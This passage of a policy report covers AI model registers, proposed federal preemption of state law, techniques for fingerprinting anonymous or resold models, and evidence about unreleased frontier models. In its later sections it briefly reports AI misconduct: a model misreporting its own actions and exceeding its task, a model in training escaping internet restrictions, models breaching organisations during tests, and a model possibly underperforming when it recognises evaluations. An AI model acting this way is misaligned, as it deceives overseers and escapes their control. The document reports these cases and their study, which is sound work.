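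The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's development or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. To use this power in time, the Secretary would have to know that the model existed. The registry alone wouldn't provide that information, so the Secretary would depend on the verifiers, the reports about internal use, and employees willing to talk.

### The case for and against a federal register

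A federal register would reach further than a state's. The bill covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping its staff and customers out of New York. It also allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a thousand times New York's daily fine for failing to file. If that penalty applied to a missing registration, a company with $500 million in revenue could owe 73% of its revenue for a full year's violation.

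Supporters of a single national standard usually cite the cost of complying with many different laws. In a discussion covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

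This argument is weak when applied to registers. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, but only a few concern frontier developers. Filling in a form with names and addresses every two years isn't a serious burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City's technology industry, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California's law as a step towards reducing the patchwork. The cost argument is stronger for incident reports, which are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

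The main objection to a federal register is that states might have to give up some of their power to regulate AI developers in exchange. As introduced, the bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Despite the word "new", the sponsors evidently meant this to cover laws already in force. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office said the bill would federalise them.

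New York would then lose its own register, which might matter little if a better federal one replaced it. The state would also lose the power to improve its register, for instance by requiring companies to name their models. If a later administration neglected the federal list, no state could replace it with its own. The repeal of the 2023 duty makes this a realistic concern, though repealing a statute is harder than revoking an executive order. As a partial substitute, the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and help enforce the rules.

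The proposal to override state AI laws was divisive from the start. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry associations among the June draft's supporters. The consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among the first to scrutinise the draft's limits on state law. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

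On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a revised summary in which federal law would set a minimum standard and more protective state laws would survive. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

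A federal floor might still endanger New York's register. Courts that compared the laws provision by provision could find the register, with its $1,000 daily fine and $500 million revenue threshold, less protective than the federal one and set it aside. If they compared the laws as a whole, the RAISE Act's stricter parts might keep the register in force. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear which comparison she intends.

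The current Congress has little time left to pass any version. It ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's registration deadline, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress and may prefer the floor, but the president, whose administration has asked for the opposite, could veto it.

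## Identifying anonymous models that the public can already use

New York's list, like most registers, depends on developers giving their names. Some developers anonymously release a test version of a model under a code name, on a comparison site or the model marketplace OpenRouter, and watch how people use it. Other models may be misnamed, because a reseller may advertise a famous model but run a cheaper one. Anyone can send these models questions, so outsiders can investigate them without the developer's help. They use model fingerprinting, which identifies a model, or the model it derives from, by measurable traits.

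### Pony Alpha and the tokenizer test

Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on February 6, 2026, free of charge and with no developer named. It processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Kilo, a coding platform that also offered the model, told users it couldn't name the developer. People guessed it was a new DeepSeek, Grok or Claude.

Two days later a blogger, davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, narrowed the possibilities by counting tokens. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build these vocabularies differently and seldom change them. One tokenizer may have a single token for "elephant", while another needs four pieces. OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request used, but the total includes hidden instructions, so the tester sends a prompt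 with and without the extra word and subtracts:

tokens("hello elephant") − tokens("hello") = 2,018 − 2,014 = 4

The blogger did this with 17 strings, including Chinese and Russian text, a long number, a web address and some computer code, and compared the counts with those of four published tokenizers. Six of the strings give the same count with all four, so only the other 11 help tell the tokenizers apart.

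| Tokenizer | Matches, all 17 strings | Matches, 11 informative strings |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 10 | 4 |

The most revealing string consisted of two control markers that GLM models use internally. Pony Alpha's tokenizer split it into two tokens, as GLM-4's does, while the other tokenizers split it into six or eight. Pony Alpha's token counts differed from GLM-4's only for a row of emoji, which davedean took as a sign that Pony Alpha was a newer model with a slightly updated tokenizer.

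GLM is the model family of Zhipu, a Beijing company also called Z.ai. On February 12, Zhipu confirmed on the social network Weibo that Pony Alpha was its new GLM-5, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026). The token counts had pointed only to the GLM family, because another company's adaptation of an older GLM model would probably have produced similar counts. The blogger settled on GLM-5 partly because people expected its release that month.

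### Hunter Alpha, Ox Alpha and the registers

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on March 11, again without a developer's name (DZRH's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*). In Reuters' tests, its responses described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025 (LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*). Many people thought it was DeepSeek's next model, but by March 19 the phone and car maker Xiaomi had admitted that the model was its own (RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026)).

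A model's answers about its own identity are weak evidence, because they may repeat training data or follow the developer's instructions. Pony Alpha's answers to certain prompts correctly identified it as GLM, but a third anonymous model, Ox Alpha, had instructions not to reveal its origin.

Ox Alpha appeared on August 20 and at its peak processed more than 5 trillion tokens in a day, according to the internet security company Netcraft. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes how the research firm CTGT identified it. All 11 of CTGT's token counts matched Zhipu's GLM-5 series. The service's maximum temperature (a setting for how much the answers vary) was exactly 1.0, the same as Zhipu's, which ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. The service also returned an error message typical of GLM models that Zhipu hosts itself. The temperature limit and error message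 concern the software around the model, so they are better evidence of who was running it than the token counts are. Zhipu confirmed the findings two days after CTGT published them.

None of these accounts mentions a register entry for any of the three models, and the registers could hardly have helped identify them. Neither the European list nor New York's was public yet. China's list may have contained entries for Zhipu's and Xiaomi's model families, but an entry for GLM wouldn't have shown that Pony Alpha was a GLM model. Each model also stayed anonymous for only about a week, much less time than a new filing takes. It is also unclear whether China's filing requirement applied to models on a foreign marketplace.

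OpenRouter must have known where it was sending its users' requests, so an official with the power to ask could have learned the provider's identity without fingerprinting.

### Characteristic answers

Token counts aren't always available, and a reseller can report false ones. Other methods examine the model's answers. LLMmap, a widely used one, sends a few specially designed questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar.

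*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies models by their answers to questions about obscure facts. Nearly every model answers questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about extremely obscure facts change each time. For some questions between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. In the paper's tests, the original models repeated such answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

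The auditor first collects these questions from the official version of the model and asks them again to find out how often it contradicts itself. From this she calculates *p*₀, a cautious upper limit on the official model's rate of disagreement with its own earlier answers. She then puts the questions to the reseller, obtains *n* usable answers and counts *k* mismatches. The test asks how likely an honest reseller would be to produce at least that many:

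P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

The auditor flags the service if the probability is below 5%. Suppose *p*₀ is 5% and the reseller gives 300 answers. An honest reseller would produce about 15 mismatches. It would produce 18 or more about a quarter of the time, so 18 mismatches are no reason for suspicion. Fewer than one in a thousand audits of an honest reseller would find 30 or more.

### Comparing distributions

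Another approach repeats the same question many times and records how often each answer occurs. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten tasks in four languages, such as naming a random number, colour or animal, or giving the result of a coin flip. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times, and all the answers together cost less than $35.

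To compare two models he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of answer frequencies are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q).

If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, their average is 70%, and the divergence is 0.881 − ½ × 0.469 − ½ × 1 ≈ 0.15. Bruckner averages the divergence over all the prompts and treats two services as the same model if the result is below a chosen limit.

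A stricter limit catches more substitutes but also rejects more honest services. At the limit where the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3%. The rates would probably be higher in a real audit, because an auditor would compare answers from two companies' servers, while the study's comparisons of a model with itself used two halves of one set of answers. Among pairs of providers that supposedly offered the same model, 10 of 34 differed enough to be classed as anomalies.

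Model Equality Testing (MET) works in a similar way but compares whole answers instead of single words.

### Comparing open weights

If the developers have published their weights, a researcher can compare two models directly. In the simplest version she treats the weights as two long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

An exact copy scores 1, and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores close to 1. Two models trained separately from different random starting values usually score close to 0. A high score is therefore strong evidence that one model derives from the other or that both derive from the same earlier model.

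Heavier changes make this harder. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on models that developers had fine-tuned, pruned (made smaller by removing parts), quantized (stored with less precise numbers) or merged with others. Two measures based on the parameters dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while TrFP stayed close to 1 for all of them. The pruning tests included Sheared-Llama, a pruned version of Meta's Llama 2 that was trained further. A pruned model has fewer weights than the original, so the two lists of weights no longer line up and the simple formula doesn't work.

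### How often the tests are wrong

When a test checks whether a service runs the model it advertises, a false positive means flagging an honest service, and a false negative means missing a substituted model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error using six of their own endpoints (access points for programs), three running the advertised model and three running a different one. Fang and colleagues tested their method and its rivals on services with the kinds of varied instructions, temperatures and added documents that an honest business might use.

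| Test conditions | Method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, own endpoints | LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, own endpoints | MET | 5% | 19% |
| Fang and colleagues, varied settings | LLMmap | 63% | 23% |
| Fang and colleagues, varied settings | MET | 97% | 0% |
| Fang and colleagues, varied settings | KBF | 0% | 0% |
| Bruckner, two halves of one collection | One-word answers | 7.3% | 7.3% |

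LLMmap's false positive rate was about twenty times as high in one study as in the other. Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 official models even without the varied settings. The rates therefore depend on the test set-up as much as on the method.

KBF's designers found no false positives in their own tests, but these included only 30 trials with honest services. They also found none in two other sets of 16 and 28 trials. If the 44 trials in those two sets were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6.6%, with 95% confidence.

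A low false positive rate matters most when few services misstate which model they run. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 services, 50 of which name the wrong model. With LLMmap's better rates, the authority would correctly flag about 48 services and wrongly flag about 29, so more than a third of the flagged services would be innocent. With a false positive rate of 31%, it would wrongly flag nearly 300. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one model derives from another, therefore also reports how many derived models a method finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of unrelated ones. A false claim that one model derives from another can have serious legal consequences.

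### Audits of resold access

Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind research papers and found 17 unofficial resellers, whose services appeared in 187 papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) failed LLMmap's check, and three more matched the right model, but unusually poorly. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like a small open GLM model.

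In four of the 11 flagged cases, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, so some of these may be errors. If all 24 endpoints had served the advertised model, LLMmap would have flagged about one at a false positive rate of 3% and seven or eight at 31%. The result suggests that substitution does happen, but 46% is an unreliable estimate of how often, even for these three resellers.

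A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee the same quality either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet their versions answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The resellers may have changed the model's settings, but the test can't show whether they did.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, though two of the seven only narrowly. Six of the seven were presented as Anthropic's Claude models. In a separate comparison of seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one.

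The most recent audit also found more suspect services among low-price resellers, though the evidence is weaker. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real models could answer and cheaper ones mostly couldn't. They flagged seven of the ten low-price services and two of the ten others. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model, seven gained or lost a flag. The resellers may have changed something, or the test may be unstable. The study can't tell which, because it didn't repeat the test on the official models.

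A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a closely related model often passed when it answered only some of the requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. Each result also covers only the period of the test.

### What a match leaves open

Fingerprinting could help check Trivium's suspicion that most of the "large models" in China's register are lightly adapted copies, at least for the models that the public can use. Bruckner couldn't distinguish the answers of one flagship model with a proprietary brand from those of an open Qwen model. Fingerprinting could also show whether an app runs the model whose filing number it displays.

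But a match wouldn't show that the company had broken a rule. The duty to file or register depends on factors such as training compute, revenue and who controls the model, which the tests don't measure. The tests also don't show who runs a service, and 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found belonged to individuals who hadn't clearly identified themselves.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprinting failed to detect that a model had been replaced with a less precise, quantized copy. Customers who paid for the full model have reason to complain about the replacement, but the failure matters less for a register, where the two would probably count as the same model.

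A wholly new model is harder to identify because the auditor has nothing to compare it with. A method that looks for the nearest known model will still name one, which may be wrong. Even with many known models for comparison, Bruckner's method named the right family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A poor match with every known model can suggest that the model is new, but the auditor needs the model's answers or weights to find that out, and outsiders have neither if the developer keeps the model inside the company.

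## Frontier models known to exist but not released

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. Outsiders could read the proof but couldn't query the model, so they couldn't fingerprint it. OpenAI's announcement leaves little doubt that the model exists, but it is harder to establish how much better it is than the models on sale, who can use it, and whether OpenAI will later sell it under another name.

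### From training to open weights

A model can go through six stages, each of which usually gives more people access than the one before.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team that trains and tests it | OpenAI's mathematics model in early September 2026 |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for the company's own work | GPT-4 in the six months before its release |
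| Outside testing | Evaluators chosen by the developer | GPT-6 Astra before September 3, 2026 |
| Limited release | Selected outside users | Claude Mythos Preview |
| General access | Anyone who accepts the standard terms and pays any fee | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | GLM-5, formerly Pony Alpha |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from Pistillo, who adds that companies may never release some models. Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes their evaluations in separate sections.

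A model can be in use while it is still being trained. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training the model since August 28 and was still training it on September 8, when it announced the proof. Partway through the project, the researchers switched to a version with more training.

It is also unclear whether this was testing or deployment. OpenAI described the project as an evaluation of the model, but the project also produced major research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment as one of three gaps that can leave internal systems outside the rules.

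This report uses "internal deployment" only for models that outsiders cannot access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any model that performs privileged tasks inside a laboratory, even if the public can use it too, and calls models without outside access "unreleased". By that definition, GPT-6 Astra probably counts as internally deployed, because OpenAI used it to help verify the Navier–Stokes proof while customers were getting access.

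### Four models that came to light in 2026

| Model | What revealed it | Stage at the time | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's announcement | Limited release | Apparently never generally available |
| Anthropic's unnamed model | An incident disclosure in July | Internal | Still unnamed |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | The Navier–Stokes proof in September | Training | Unreleased, with no date given |
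| GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper report that OpenAI confirmed | Internal testing | Shelved |

Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026. AISI tested it, as did METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher.

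*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why a company might stop at a limited release. A public release gives the new model to defenders and attackers at once, whereas a limited release lets defenders start fixing weaknesses while attackers still have the previous generation. With the paper's settings, the limited release reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The benefit comes from the gap between the two sides' models, so it would shrink if attackers got an equally good model elsewhere.

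Anthropic's unnamed model is the most obscure of the four. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the model was involved in break-ins during misconfigured tests, along with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic may since have released it as a version of Opus or Fable, its two main product lines, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the model's name.

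Much more is known about OpenAI's mathematics model. On September 1, the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

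The model may be older than its training date suggests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28. If this was the same run, it probably started from a model that had already completed pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) attributes to the same model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts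 From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, could in principle be the internal mathematics model under a product name. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions no connection. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi found the released model extremely impressive in some respects and disappointingly similar to earlier models in others. That review doesn't sound like a description of the internal model, which OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", although OpenAI might have released a weakened version of it.

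The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

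A developer may keep using a model after shelving it. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of these. If so, the public is now using a model built from one that was never released.

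The name can also mislead. On November 10, OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra among its releases, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who looked only for "GPT-6.1" might conclude that Astra, the shelved model, had been released.

Even the number of unreleased models is uncertain. On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models that month, or at least three if the mathematics model was neither of these.

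### Ranking the evidence

Outsiders can use seven kinds of evidence that a company has a private model stronger than its public ones. The table ranks them by how well they support the claims that the model exists and that it is stronger.

| Evidence | Existence | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent evaluation | Conclusive | Measured on particular tasks | Shows that testers had it |
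| 2. Results outsiders can check | Strong, but may not identify the model | Sets a minimum | Little |
| 3. Incident reports | Strong | Shows what it did once | Shows that the company was running it |
| 4. Regulatory filings | Strong | Usually little | Depends on what the law asks |
| 5. Developer statements | Strong | Weak without scores | Often states who has it |
| 6. Staff testimony | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Good for the person's own team |
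| 7. Leaks | Weak until confirmed | Weak | Weak |

Developer statements are among the strongest evidence that an unreleased model exists. A company can easily exaggerate how good its model is, but it has much less to gain from inventing one.

**Independent evaluation** ranks first because the evaluator has actually used the model and can give public models the same tasks. But the developer usually decides who gets access and for how long. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, notes that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. (An AI model did the research for that survey, with spot checks by a person.)

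The version outsiders test may also differ from the one customers get. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed on biology tests as a result. OpenAI found little progress in biology in its own tests, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a private model's abilities than a high one.

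Results outsiders can check are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score that only the company has seen. If a computer accepts a Lean proof, the reasoning is valid whoever wrote it, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection had been formalised in this way. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

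A valid proof shows what the model, its tools and its computing budget achieved together. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost

130,000 × $40 = $5.2 million.

Few outsiders could spend this much to test whether a public model would have done the same. By contrast, Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results that an internal version of Astra produced in the summer. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

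The October release improved on this by giving the number of problems attempted. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, since one group of papers may answer several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor. A fairer test uses problems chosen by someone else. In February 2026, outside mathematicians set ten research problems for the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

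Training data can also make a model look more original than it is. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI calls this unlikely but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped its models, and adds that the proofs differ significantly.

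The independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted have asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community can't access (Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026)). If the laboratories agreed, research would be fairer, but outsiders would have less evidence about private models.

**Incident reports** are convincing evidence that an unreleased model exists, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. They can also contain details that no product announcement would include. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Incidents are weaker evidence of capability. When a model escapes from a badly configured test, the configuration is part of the explanation, and a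 public model might have escaped too.

Regulatory filings should be more reliable than press releases, since a false filing can bring a penalty. For now, outsiders can learn almost nothing about private models from them, because most filings are confidential and New York's public list need not name any models.

**Developer statements** are worth reading closely. OpenAI gave no scores when it called the mathematics model significantly more capable than Astra, so readers can't tell whether the difference extends beyond mathematics. In November it described GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. Statements that damage the company, such as the admission that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions, are more credible than claims that help sell a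 product.

Press coverage adds little if every article relies on the same announcement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) both reported that the model was internal, but that information came from OpenAI. They count as one piece of evidence about the model, even if the journalists checked the mathematics separately.

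**Staff testimony** can reveal things a company would prefer not to publish, but employees may know only about their own project. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that staff no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. When employees speak for the company, their testimony is closer to a developer statement. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In his post, which Willison quotes in part, he distinguished the model from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release.

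**Leaks** come last because details change as people pass them on. For example, OpenAI's project began after a rumour led it to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, when they had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

### When a model counts as publicly released

People often mean different things when they call a model "released". A workable test for a register is that a model is publicly released from the day anyone in at least one country can use it on standard terms, without individual approval. The result applies only to the version and safeguards those people receive.

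Access is private if users must apply and wait for the company's decision, but not if they only have to pay a published price. Under this test, an anonymous model such as Pony Alpha counts as publicly released from its first day on OpenRouter.

| Model or version | Who could get it | Publicly released? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal version of Astra, August 1, 2026 | OpenAI, perhaps with chosen testers | No |
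| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | A limited set of organisations | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards, November 17 | Paying subscribers and API customers | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals | Separately approved users | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected users | No |

OpenAI publicly announced *GPT-6 Astra* on September 3, but paying ChatGPT users got access only in the following days. A register that used the announcement date would record the public release slightly too early.

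The version matters because developers sometimes update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a safety report on October updates to two models that kept their September names. GPT-6 Sol is still public, but the version that a researcher tested in September may no longer be available.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are harder to classify because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic described both in one safety report, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, in June 2026. Fable 5 passes the test because it is the version for ordinary customers. Those customers don't receive the model with Mythos 5's safeguards, so their access to Fable 5 doesn't count as a public release of Mythos 5.

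The most accurate entry would therefore list one trained model with two forms of access. Two entries would count the same training run twice, and a single entry marked "released" would hide the form that regulators may worry about more. In the same report, Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Fingerprinting might not tell the two forms apart, since their answers to harmless questions should be very similar.

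The distinction also depends on how well the safeguards work. If users of Fable 5 could reliably get around them, the public would in practice have much of what Mythos 5 offers. According to thezvi, OpenAI adjusted what its GPT-6.2 models refuse after tests showed that they had become less resistant to attempts to get around their safeguards.

Employees may use a different version of a model from the one released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but calls this speculative because outsiders can see so little. If so, a company can have both a publicly released model and an unreleased configuration of it.

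Public access can also end, as it did for two of Anthropic's models under the export controls of June 2026. A register therefore needs to record the dates on which each form of access began and ended.

### How far ahead internal models are

Nobody outside the companies can test every private model against every public one, so most estimates of how far private models are ahead compare dates. The estimates differ partly because they measure different intervals.

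| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training to release | About 7 months |
| GPT-4 | First internal availability to release | 6 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | Time the company kept it secret | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training to release | 2 to 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | First published results to start of release | At least 33 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First known use to early December 2026 | 3 months so far |

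The first and third figures come from Redwood Research. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the original version, which came out about seven months before he wrote, or six to nine months if he meant the updated version, which came out about three months before.

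The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers the period from August 1, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, to September 3. It is a minimum, because the model must have existed for some time before it produced the ten results.

There is no clear sign that release delays are getting longer. Redwood Research thinks competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing. In its research on AI chips, Epoch AI notes that companies often announce models publicly weeks or months after training ends.

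The mathematics model is consistent with this, because a company can release each model quickly and still have a better one it hasn't released. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it began training the mathematics model and five days before it announced that model's first major result.

The lead also depends on when somebody measures it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and releases each one two months later. For two months out of every four, its best finished model is four months newer than the best one the public can use, and for the rest of the time they are the same model. The average lead is two months, but an observer who measures it once will find either four months or none.

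Converting time into capability requires another assumption. A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. If private models follow the same trend, a lead of three months is worth

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points,

and one of ten months nearly 12. But OpenAI described the performance of its mathematics model as a "step change", which suggests that a private model can be further ahead than the calendar implies. And if AI speeds up AI research, the same delay will correspond to a larger difference in capability.

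Average delays based on released models are probably too low as well. They leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no release date, and will leave out the mathematics model until OpenAI releases it. A proper estimate would count such models as having delays of at least a certain length, the way medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends.

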